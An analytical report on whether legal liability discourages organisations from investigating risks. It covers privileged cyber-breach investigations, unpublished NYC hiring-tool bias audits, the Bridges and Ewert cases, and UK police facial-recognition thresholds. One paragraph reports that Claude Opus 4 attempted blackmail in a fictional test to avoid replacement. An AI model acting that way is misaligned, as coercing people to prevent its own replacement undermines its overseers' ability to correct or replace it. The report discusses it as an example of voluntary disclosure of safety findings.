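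It is too early to say whether the verdicts have led companies to do less research. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes concern, growing since Haugen's disclosures, that firms may cut sensitive studies or restrict access to internal data, and warns that AI companies could do the same. This is a prediction. The tightening that Sattizahn describes came after a leak and well before the verdicts. A leak brings both bad publicity and lawsuits, and either might lead a company to restrict research.

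### Findings that lawyers keep off paper

Better evidence about the effect of legal risk comes from companies that have suffered cyberattacks. After a breach, a company usually brings in outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. It often has a law firm hire and direct them, because American law lets a company withhold from the other side in a lawsuit some communications made to obtain legal advice and some documents prepared for expected litigation.

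*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, to examine how legal privilege affects investigations of cybersecurity incidents. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers asked about written reports always encouraged investigators to produce one, and about half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it "would have to document all the screw ups".

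Many lawyers blamed two court rulings for a decline in written reports on breaches. The rulings, from 2020 and 2021, concerned breaches at the bank Capital One and the convenience-store chain Rutter's, and in both cases the court refused to keep the investigators' report confidential. One lawyer recalled that about 75% of cases had a written report before the Capital One ruling, and said that at least 75% now had none.

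The lawyers were also more likely to allow a full report if the company's security had been good. Several said they would avoid one if security had been very poor, the company had responded negligently, or a lawsuit was likely. One asked for a full report only when the breach had affected nobody, because then there was no risk that anyone outside the company would see it. The worst breaches, from which a company has most to learn, are therefore the least likely to leave a written record.

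When lawyers did allow a report, they often kept recommendations out of it. One explained that if investigators recommended nine improvements and the client made only three, a later victim could use the other six against the client. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that leaving out recommendations makes the company less safe. Complex technical advice is hard to explain aloud, the people who heard it may leave, and the technical staff have no document to show managers when they ask for money.

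The companies in this study did investigate, so the study is evidence about hiding results and failing to record them. Tests done before a breach usually get even less protection from disclosure. After a breach, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the court treated the audits as ordinary business and did not let Premera withhold them. A test that Halden ran before releasing its chatbot would be much more like Premera's audits than like an investigation for a lawsuit.

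There are other explanations for the missing reports. Some law firms handle thousands of breaches a year at low hourly rates, following a set routine that leaves little time for written reports. Several interviewees thought specialist law firms exaggerate the need for secrecy because it keeps them in charge. Lawyers complained that investigators fill reports with stock recommendations to sell further services, so the investigators' testimony is not disinterested either.

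Fear of litigation explains more easily than cost or routine why a lawyer would allow a report on a well-defended company and forbid one on a careless company. But Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. They also did not interview the companies' in-house lawyers, and the before-and-after figures come from one lawyer's memory.

Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose written reports. But Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers covering AI systems encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim. A company that wanted its claim paid would then have a reason to write down what went wrong.

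### Audits that nobody can find

New York City has tried to make employers look for discrimination in their hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that rely on certain automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law does not require any particular result.

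Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audits as a job applicant might for *Null Compliance*. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked what the students had found and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other kinds of work.

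Wright and colleagues explain that outsiders cannot tell whether the other 373 employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So two employers could use identical software, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the public has no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

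Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for a missing audit. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor in the new auditing industry. It may have kept a completed audit private, sent applicants the notice by email or post, or put the documents where nobody could find them.

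A wider search by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), reported in *Auditing the Audits*, gave a similar result. They spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms. An industry report found that more than 98% of those firms use software to track applicants. Such software often uses AI, but the law does not necessarily cover it.

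The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish the results. One employer published an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, though perhaps only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

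An employer that withholds an audit it has already paid for cannot be doing so to save the cost of an audit, and it evidently had access to an expert. Wright and colleagues suggest that its lawyers may consider publishing the audit riskier than breaking the law. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one violation lasting a year, while a discrimination suit can cost much more, and the audit would help the people suing. Embarrassment is another possible motive, and neither motive explains much about employers that never commissioned an audit.

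Even a published audit can leave a problem undiscovered. In the audits Wright and colleagues studied, employers left out a fifth of the impact ratios because the group made up less than 2% of the data, an omission the city's rules allow. Gerchick and colleagues found that the records lacked many applicants' sex or ethnicity, and that tools that appeared to pass the 0.8 test could fail it once the missing people were taken into account.

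Weak enforcement is at least as good an explanation as fear of being sued for why some employers never looked for problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The comptroller called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The responsible department relied on complaints, but 75% of test calls by the comptroller's staff to the city's hotline never reached it. The department found one problem in 32 published audits, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

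If the department caught one offender in 17 and fined each one $547,500, the expected fine would be about $32,000 a year. That estimate is high, because an employer that has posted nothing is harder to catch than one whose audit is online. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers to prepare for stricter enforcement by considering a "privileged review" of their audits with outside lawyers. Schwarcz and colleagues found the same method in cyber investigations.

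Some New York employers seem to have responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. In those cases, the audit is missing because there was nothing to audit. Dropping a biased tool could be a success for the law, but without a test nobody knows whether the tool was biased.

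### AI developers that publish bad results

Liability does not always make companies hide bad news, since AI developers publish some of it themselves. In May 2025, Anthropic reported, though no law required it to, that its model Claude Opus 4 often attempted blackmail in a fictional test, threatening to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and browser.

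Developers may have several reasons to publish such results. Some staff and managers may think other researchers need to know. Customers who know a developer runs tests may also assume the worst if it says nothing, as buyers do in Polinsky and Shavell's model of voluntary disclosure. Reporting a dangerous ability can advertise how powerful the model is. And if insurers use test scores to set prices, as Trout and colleagues advise, a developer that cannot show its results may pay more for cover.

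The legal risk is also fairly low, because the blackmailed engineer was fictional and could not sue. A study finding that a chatbot had made real teenagers more depressed would be much more useful to a claimant, and this kind of research seems scarce. The National CIO Review notes that AI companies study how their models behave, but that much less information is public about how the products affect people in everyday use.

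Fear of lawsuits could explain this pattern, but so could more innocent causes. A developer can run a model through thousands of artificial conversations in a day, while a good study of users may take months and require the users' consent and experts in psychology. Engineers are also likely to study what they know how to measure. As with the New York audits, outsiders can count only the results that companies publish, so they cannot infer from the published bad results how many others stay private.

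### How much of this is due to liability?

The best test would change the legal risk without changing the cost of investigating. The cyber interviews come closest. Lawyers say they asked for fewer written reports after the Capital One ruling, although the reports cost no more than before, and they avoid them most when a lawsuit is likely. The unpublished New York audits are similar evidence, although fear of bad publicity could also explain why they were not published. For tobacco, a court found that avoiding liability was one of several motives.

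All of this is better evidence that organisations hide and stop research than that they avoid starting it. The most direct testimony that they avoid starting it is Sattizahn's account of studies that lawyers refused to approve, which Meta disputes. In other cases, an organisation may have skipped a test because it feared the result, but it could equally be that nobody wanted to pay for the test or thought of doing it. The same uncertainty applies to missing safety data on chemicals, and to police forces that buy facial recognition software without checking it for bias.

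The cause affects which remedy is likely to work. If Halden's engineers want to test the chatbot but its lawyers will not let them, barring the results from use in court could be enough to get the test done. If Halden has no interest in the answer, that protection would change nothing, and neither would a duty to test if the regulator enforced it the way New York enforced its audit law.

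## What have courts required under equality duties, and what changed afterwards?

British public bodies must investigate some risks of discrimination before anyone shows that discrimination has happened. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. The leading case on AI concerns a police force that used facial recognition software without finding out whether it was biased.

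### The Bridges case

In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal examined a facial recognition system that the force had used about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, mostly at large public events. Cameras scanned perhaps 500,000 faces, and software compared each one with a watchlist of several hundred people. The software gave each pair of faces a similarity score and alerted an officer if the score passed a threshold. The officer then decided whether the faces matched.

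Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, said the cameras had scanned him twice. He was not on a watchlist and did not claim that the software had mistaken him for someone who was. He argued that the force had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. The lower court dismissed the whole claim. It found "an air of unreality" about the equality argument, because there was no firm evidence that the software discriminated and the force had no reason in 2017 to suspect that it did.

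The Court of Appeal unanimously ruled for Bridges on equality, although it had no better evidence of bias than the lower court. Bridges complained that the police force had never properly considered whether the software might be biased. He did not allege that it was, and he brought no claim for discrimination. The judges said that the lower court had "put the cart before the horse" by looking for evidence of bias first. The duty is meant to ensure that a public body "does not inadvertently overlook information" that it should take into account.

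The judges applied principles from an earlier case, *R (Bracking) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2013). A public body must meet the duty before and while it considers a policy, and must keep meeting it afterwards. It must do so rigorously and with an open mind, and it cannot delegate the duty. It must get any relevant information it lacks, which often means consulting the people affected. But once a court is satisfied that the body has properly understood the effects on equality, the body decides how much weight to give them.

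The Bracking case shows how much freedom this leaves. The court quashed a government decision to close the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people to live in their own homes. Ministers reconsidered, reached the same decision and closed the fund in 2015.

Both sides in Bridges accepted that the equality duty is a duty of process, not outcome. The judges thought this made it no less important, because a good process tends to lead to better decisions and makes public bodies accountable whatever they decide. They explained that Parliament introduced the modern duty in 2000, after the Stephen Lawrence Inquiry found institutional racism. The older law held people liable only if someone could show they had acted unlawfully. Parliament wanted public bodies to examine their own practices without waiting for such a case.

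The duty requires a public body to take reasonable steps to find out how a policy might affect different groups, but it "does not require the impossible".

### Why the police's answers failed

South Wales Police pointed out that an officer checked every alert before anyone approached a member of the public. The lower court had called this an important failsafe. The Court of Appeal replied that people make mistakes too, especially when identifying someone they have never met. More fundamentally, the duty required the force to find out whether its software was biased, which the officer's check did not do.

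The force also had figures from a police constable, Dominic Edgell, who had reviewed 290 alerts, 82 of them correct and 208 false. About 98% of the correct alerts and 98.5% of the false ones involved people recorded as "white north European". Among women, 82% of alerts were false, compared with 66% among men, but many of the women's false alerts were matches with two people on the watchlist whose features were unusually generic. Edgell concluded that he had seen no bias.

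These figures could not give an error rate for each group, because the system had deleted the data on everyone who did not trigger an alert. About 205 of the false alerts involved white people and 3 involved people from ethnic minorities. Suppose 100,000 people walked past the cameras. If 1,500 of them belonged to ethnic minorities, the software wrongly flagged about 0.2% of each group. If only 300 did, it wrongly flagged 1% of them, five times the rate for white people. If 7,000 did, it wrongly flagged them at a lower rate than white people.

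The judges accepted that the force could not recover this information, because it deleted the data to protect people's privacy. But the software might have had a built-in bias, and the force could have looked for it in another way.

Its last evidence came from Paul Roberts, an executive at a subsidiary of NEC, the company that developed the software. Roberts said that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnic groups, but that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist whose evidence Bridges relied on, answered that this was not enough to rule out bias, though he could not say that the software was biased either, because he had no access to the data.

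The judges did not decide which expert was right. They noted that the force had obtained Roberts's statement to answer the lawsuit and had never tried to satisfy itself about the software, either directly or through an independent check. They said NEC's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not excuse the force from a duty it could not delegate. The force was only trialling the software, but that did not excuse it either. If anything, a public body should take more care to gather information before and during a trial.

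This gives public bodies a reason to ask their suppliers for evidence. If an NHS hospital licensed Halden's chatbot, it would have to take reasonable steps to find out whether the chatbot gave the dangerous advice more often to some groups, such as older patients. Halden's refusal to share its test results would not excuse the hospital from doing so. But the equality duty would not require the hospital to check for a fault that endangered everyone equally, and it would not normally bind Halden.

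Bridges won a declaration that the force had broken the law, which both sides agreed was the only remedy required. The court did not order the force to test the software, stop using it or pay compensation. Under section 156 of the Equality Act, a breach of the duty does not in itself entitle anyone to sue for damages. The force did not appeal, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary. The judges said they hoped any force planning to use the technology would want to do everything reasonable to make sure its software was not biased.

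### A duty to check in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada had reached a similar result two years earlier in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), under a law about the accuracy of information. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis prisoner, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The Métis are one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. His results on the tools were one factor in decisions about his security classification and parole.

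The law required the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was as accurate as possible. An appeal court had rejected Ewert's claim because he had not proved that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results for Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he did not have to prove this, because the question was whether the service had taken all reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. In practice, a claimant may still need to show some reason to doubt a tool's accuracy.

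Ewert had no difficulty with that, because the service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done nothing to check these five. The majority ruled that if the service wanted to keep using the five tools, it must at least research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to change how it used them or stop using them. Two judges dissented on this point because they thought the law only required the service to keep accurate records of facts such as a prisoner's age, criminal history and test scores.

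All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To show that using the tools was arbitrary, he had to prove that their use had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. To show unequal treatment, he needed evidence that the tools actually overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. His expert, Stephen Hart, thought some cultural bias was likely but could not say whether it was slight or profound, and testified that nobody had completed the analyses needed to rule it out.

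Ewert therefore won one claim because the research was missing, but its absence also helped to defeat his other claims. He won almost two decades after his first complaint, and the remedy was again only a declaration, which did not invalidate any decision that the prison service had made using the tools.

### When a claimant must prove a disparity

Claimants face a similar problem under the British law on indirect discrimination, in section 19 of the Equality Act. A claimant must identify a practice that applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The practice must also put the claimant at that disadvantage, or be capable of doing so. The defendant can then justify the practice by showing that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

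This is a duty of outcome, because the claim fails without evidence of a disparity. Bridges would have struggled to provide any, because the force had deleted most of the data, NEC would not disclose its training data, and no one had independently tested the software for the force. When an organisation never checks for discrimination, other people can find it very hard to prove.

But if the claimant has the evidence, indirect discrimination law is more demanding than the equality duty. A court can award compensation, and it decides for itself whether the defendant's reasons justify the disadvantage. Under the equality duty, a public body that has properly considered a disparity has much more freedom to accept it.

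### What the tests found

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police in 2023, more than two years after the Bridges judgment. It ran photographs of people of known sex and ethnicity through the software and counted the mistakes, which did not require NEC's training data.

The results depended heavily on the match threshold. At 0.6, the default setting, which the Metropolitan Police used, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups, according to ID Tech Wire. At 0.64 there were no false matches. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported that false matches became more common at 0.58 and 0.56 and disproportionately affected Black people. The Metropolitan Police had paused its use of live facial recognition, and said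 the laboratory's first results gave it the confidence to resume.

These tests could not establish whether the software was biased when it scanned Bridges. Roberts had told the court that NEC usually released a new version of the algorithm every year.

The laboratory later tested a different system, which all British forces use to search the Police National Database. Officers submit a photograph of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and an algorithm made by Cognitec looks for similar faces among about 19 million pictures of people in police custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches a month.

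The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested software with photographs from 401 volunteers. Most of the volunteers came from agencies for actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The laboratory searched for them in a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. The database included another picture of the volunteer in some searches but not in others, where any face the software returned was a false match.

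With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 99.9% of searches for people in the database, but it also returns faces when the person is not there. The table shows the results at different thresholds. The false match rate is the percentage of searches for people not in the database that returned at least one face.

| Match threshold | Right person found | False matches, Black | False matches, Asian | False matches, white | False matches, Black women |
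|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. That ratio is imprecise, because the margin of error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between the Black and Asian rates is not statistically significant. The high rate for Black people came mostly from women, since the rate for Black men was only 0.4%.

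A very high threshold removed the false matches but created a different disparity. At 0.90 the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

False matches mainly affect people whose pictures are already in the database, and the software usually confuses people of the same sex and ethnic group. A Black woman whom the police photographed years ago might therefore appear among the possible suspects for a crime in a town she has never visited, and she might never find out.

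The error rates in real searches could be higher or lower than in the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, whereas the police often have only blurred footage. The real database is about a hundred times larger, which gives the software more chances to find a lookalike. But trained officers review the results, and the laboratory did not test how many false matches they catch.

### The threshold that went up and came down

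Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe internal documents about what the police did with these findings. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold, and this greatly reduced the bias. A month later, police leaders reversed the decision because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

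If police make 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500 in the number of searches with a possible match. The harm to policing depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, and the reported figures do not separate correct matches from false ones.

The laboratory's results allow a rough guess if we assume that the higher threshold was 0.90 and that real photographs scored like the volunteers'. The software would then find about 92% of the people in the database, so a 14% success rate would mean that about 15% of searches were for people in it. At the lower threshold, nearly three-quarters of the searches with a possible match would have returned only the wrong people. But correct matches score lower when images are poor, so the police may have lost many more good leads than this calculation suggests.

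The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using. According to the Home Office's summary, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at the police's operational setting. Of the five thresholds in the table, only those of 0.80 or lower come close to that rate, which suggests the police were using one in that range. If they were using 0.75, more than a third of searches for Black women who were not in the database would have returned a false match under the laboratory's conditions.

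The Home Office minister Hanson said in *Biometrics* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and that the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025. The public learned of the findings in December 2025, when the Home Office published the report. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the problem only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing", given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

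Hanson said the Home Office had briefed the regulator before publication. Both accounts can be true, but a briefing a week before publication came too late for the regulator to comment on the threshold while police leaders were deciding it. Section 149 does not itself require a public body to report its findings to a regulator.

The Home Office replied that it had already bought a replacement algorithm, which it planned to test in early 2026. It stressed that a trained user and an investigating officer must review every possible match, and that police must look for other evidence before they act. Police chiefs had reissued training and updated their equality assessments. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, although nobody knows how many people the police had questioned by mistake.

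A human check carries more legal weight here than it did in Bridges, where South Wales Police offered it as a substitute for finding out about bias. The Home Office and the police chiefs knew about the bias, so they could legitimately argue that the check limited its effects. The strength of that argument depends on how well officers do the checking.

Inspectors found in 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was not evidence or that they had to make further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Others made too few enquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and acted inappropriately. The inspectors also found in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic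 minorities.

The replacement, made by Idemia, may reduce the problem. The laboratory found that the new system can achieve high accuracy at settings with no significant difference between groups. But the Home Office wrote in its summary of those tests that police can consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The police could therefore lower the new system's threshold too.

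Upgrading the old software might also have helped. The police database was using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

Some police forces have put investigative leads first. Essex Police, however, paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

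### Why the next court case did not settle the matter

*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) looked like a chance for the High Court to apply the equality duty to a police force that had tested its software. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, was walking near London Bridge in February 2024 when live facial recognition matched him with a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist. Police stopped and questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, joined the claim.

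The claimants challenged the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 facial recognition policy under the European Convention on Human Rights. They argued that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for, so it was not clear enough to count as law. In April 2026 the court dismissed the claim because the policy limited the places, purposes and watchlists in ways that the South Wales policy had not.

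The claimants did not argue that the force had breached section 149, so the court had no reason to decide whether it had made adequate enquiries about bias. They did raise concerns about the policy's effect on ethnic minorities, but these did not persuade the judges that it was unlawful. William Page, a legal scholar writing on the law blog Inforrm, called this a missed opportunity.

An equality claim might still have been hard to win. Unlike South Wales Police in 2020, the Metropolitan Police could point to an independent test that found no significant bias at its usual setting. The system's mistaking Thompson for his brother was weak evidence of racial bias, since brothers often look alike. Thompson has said he intends to appeal, but there appears to be no appeal judgment yet.

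### What the duty achieved, and what it left to the police

Independent testing has become much more common since Bridges. The National Physical Laboratory has tested NEC's software, the police database and its replacement, and a live system described in the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*. It has published error rates by group, which South Wales Police did not know in 2020. Police use of the technology has also expanded, and by March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

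The judgment probably contributed to this testing, but it was not the only influence. American government tests in 2019 had drawn attention to bias in facial recognition. The Home Office commissioned the database tests partly to guide its investment decisions, alongside plans for many more searches. It was slow to act on earlier warnings. Wilding and Boffey report that its own tests in 2022 had found more false matches for women than for men, and differences between racial groups.

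Even a good test of the software gives little information about how officers use it. In 2025, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those South Wales Police officers chose to scan with their phones, but about 7% of the local population and 11% of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026). The force said it was reviewing its approach. Similarly, the National Physical Laboratory says that in database searches, the mix of people the police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the algorithm's bias does.

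The reversal on the threshold shows a more serious limit of a duty to find out, because the police already knew about the bias and the duty did not ensure that they fixed it. The same was true in the example where Halden tested its chatbot and left the fault in place. No court seems to have decided whether the reversal was lawful. The police could argue that they had commissioned a test, understood the results and weighed the bias against the loss of leads. Under the Bracking principles, how much weight to give each was largely up to them.

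A claimant could answer that the police had not considered the question rigorously enough, since they changed their minds within a month under pressure from forces that wanted more leads. The laboratory's results also suggest a compromise threshold of 0.85, which would have cut the false match rate for Black women to 1.2%, from 9.9% at 0.80, and still found 97.4% of the people who were in the database. If the police never considered an intermediate setting or a newer version of the software, a court might find that they had not shown due regard, but it would probably only tell them to reconsider.

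An indirect discrimination claim would put more pressure on the police, because they would have to justify the disparity itself. The laboratory's figures now provide the kind of evidence that was missing in Bridges. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and unlikely to survive legal scrutiny. The police would reply that they use the searches to catch dangerous criminals, and that officers check the results.

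Finding someone to bring the claim is harder. Bridges knew he had walked past the cameras, and Thompson knew the police had stopped him. But people who appear in a list of possible database matches usually have no way of knowing it, so there may be good evidence of a disparity and no claimant who can use it.

A regulator could act without waiting for someone to bring a claim. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced plans for a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. If those standards limited the difference in error rates between groups, the police could no longer lower a threshold just to get more leads.

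## How do product safety laws punish a failure to look?

The equality duty fell on the police forces that used facial recognition software, not on NEC, which built it. Product safety laws put the duty to investigate mainly on manufacturers, which can test a product before anyone uses it. The laws differ in what a regulator must show before punishing a firm for failing to investigate, and in how much investigation they require.

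### Necessary research

Section 6 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act* (1974) applies to anyone who designs, makes, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when people at work set it up, use it, clean it or maintain it. They must also carry out or arrange whatever testing this requires.

Designers and manufacturers must also carry out or arrange "any necessary research" to discover risks to health or safety and, so far as is reasonably practicable, to eliminate or minimise them. Manufacturers of substances for use at work have the same duty.

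The phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" applies to eliminating risks but not to discovering them. A manufacturer can defend leaving a known risk in place if removing it would cost far too much, but the text contains no such exception for failing to discover a risk. Only the word "necessary" limits the duty to discover risks, and section 6 does not define it. A court would probably still consider the cost of a study when deciding whether it was necessary.

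A firm does not have to repeat someone else's research if it is reasonable to rely on the results. A company that builds a machine around a standard motor can therefore rely on the motor maker's tests. Its reliance would be harder to justify if those tests covered a different use, or if it had only an assurance like the one NEC gave South Wales Police. The duty also covers only matters within the firm's control, but an importer cannot use this limit to avoid responsibility for what a foreign designer or manufacturer did.

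Section 6 also disregards a risk if someone shows that it could not reasonably have been foreseen. A risk can meet the standard of reasonable foreseeability even if the firm did not foresee it. The more sensible reading is that a hazard was foreseeable if the necessary research would have revealed it, because otherwise a firm could defeat the research duty by never studying the hazard. This reading is close to the approach Ben-Shahar recommends for injury claims.

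Proving a breach is harder than the wording suggests. In the EGS case, the Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hope's remark in Chargot that sections 4 to 6 list particular measures, so a prosecutor must identify how the defendant fell short. An inspector who thinks a manufacturer should have studied what a solvent does to the lungs has to specify the missing study and show that it was necessary, which takes some of the knowledge the study was supposed to produce.

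Prosecutions under section 6 have been rare. Factory inspectors brought 134 charges against employers under section 6 from 1975 to 1983, compared with 2,234 under section 2, which protects a firm's own workers, according to figures given to Parliament in 1984 and printed in Hansard. The figures count all types of companies as employers. Only nine of the section 6 charges came in the last three of those years. Inspectors won convictions on 83% of the section 6 charges and 88% of the section 2 charges.

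These figures are old and leave out the other inspectorates. They also do not separate missing research from unsafe design or poor instructions, so we cannot tell from them whether inspectors ever prosecuted anyone purely for failing to investigate. More recently, the law firm CMS described section 6 as "far less prosecuted" than sections 2 and 3. Its example was a case in which an overseas manufacturer and a British supplier both pleaded guilty over an unsafe machine that had injured someone, though CMS stresses that the offence does not require harm.

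The low numbers have innocent explanations. Britain has far more employers than manufacturers. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, section 6 also applies only where no more specific product law does. Most new machinery now comes under separate regulations, leaving section 6 to cover things like second-hand products, hired equipment and fairground rides.

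The machinery regulations make a failure to look easier to detect. A manufacturer must compile a technical file showing how its machine meets the safety requirements and give it to the authorities on request. An inspector can then look for gaps in the file without first working out what research the manufacturer should have done.

### Exposing people to risk

Inspectors have used sections 2 and 3 much more often. Neither section mentions research, and a possibility of danger is enough, as in the Science Museum case.

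R v Chargot settled how much else the prosecution must prove. The case arose from the death of Shaun Riley, an employee who was driving a dumper truck, in January 2003. According to Horlock and Snarr, in *Proving it in reverse*, the issue was whether the prosecution had to identify particular acts or omissions or only show a risk of injury. The House of Lords held that showing a risk was enough. Sections 2 and 3 prescribe a result, and the prosecution has to prove only that the employer did not achieve it.

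A prosecutor can therefore win under section 3 without saying which test the defendant should have run, but must name that test under section 6. Although section 3 does not mention research, in practice it may do more than section 6 to punish a failure to do it.

The Court of Appeal's *Exolum Pipeline System LTD v Health And Safety Executive* (2024) shows that a company's own beliefs matter little. Exolum runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines. In 2016 thieves drilled into one of them in Lincolnshire, and Exolum sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018 contractors found more fuel in the groundwater nearby, and a resident complained of the smell. A pressure test was inconclusive. Managers decided to analyse samples of the fuel, but apparently nobody followed this up. They also decided to dig down and inspect the clamp.

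The petrol in the pipe was under enough pressure to shoot out of a hole at around 250 miles per hour. Exolum's policy for a suspected leak was to reduce the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel, but it did neither before digging. The team found pure petrol in a vent pipe and then noticed a stronger smell, but managers told them to carry on. When they uncovered the clamp, it was dripping like a tap. Exolum evacuated the workers, and nobody was hurt.

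The judges rejected Exolum's argument that the danger had been hypothetical because the leak turned out to be small. They said it was "pure chance" that the leak was not larger, and irrelevant that senior managers had not expected to find a serious one. They upheld the convictions but reduced the total fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million.

Exolum's offence lay in how it tried to find out whether it had a problem. Under sections 2 and 3, a company gets credit for investigating only if its inquiries help to show that it did everything reasonably practicable.

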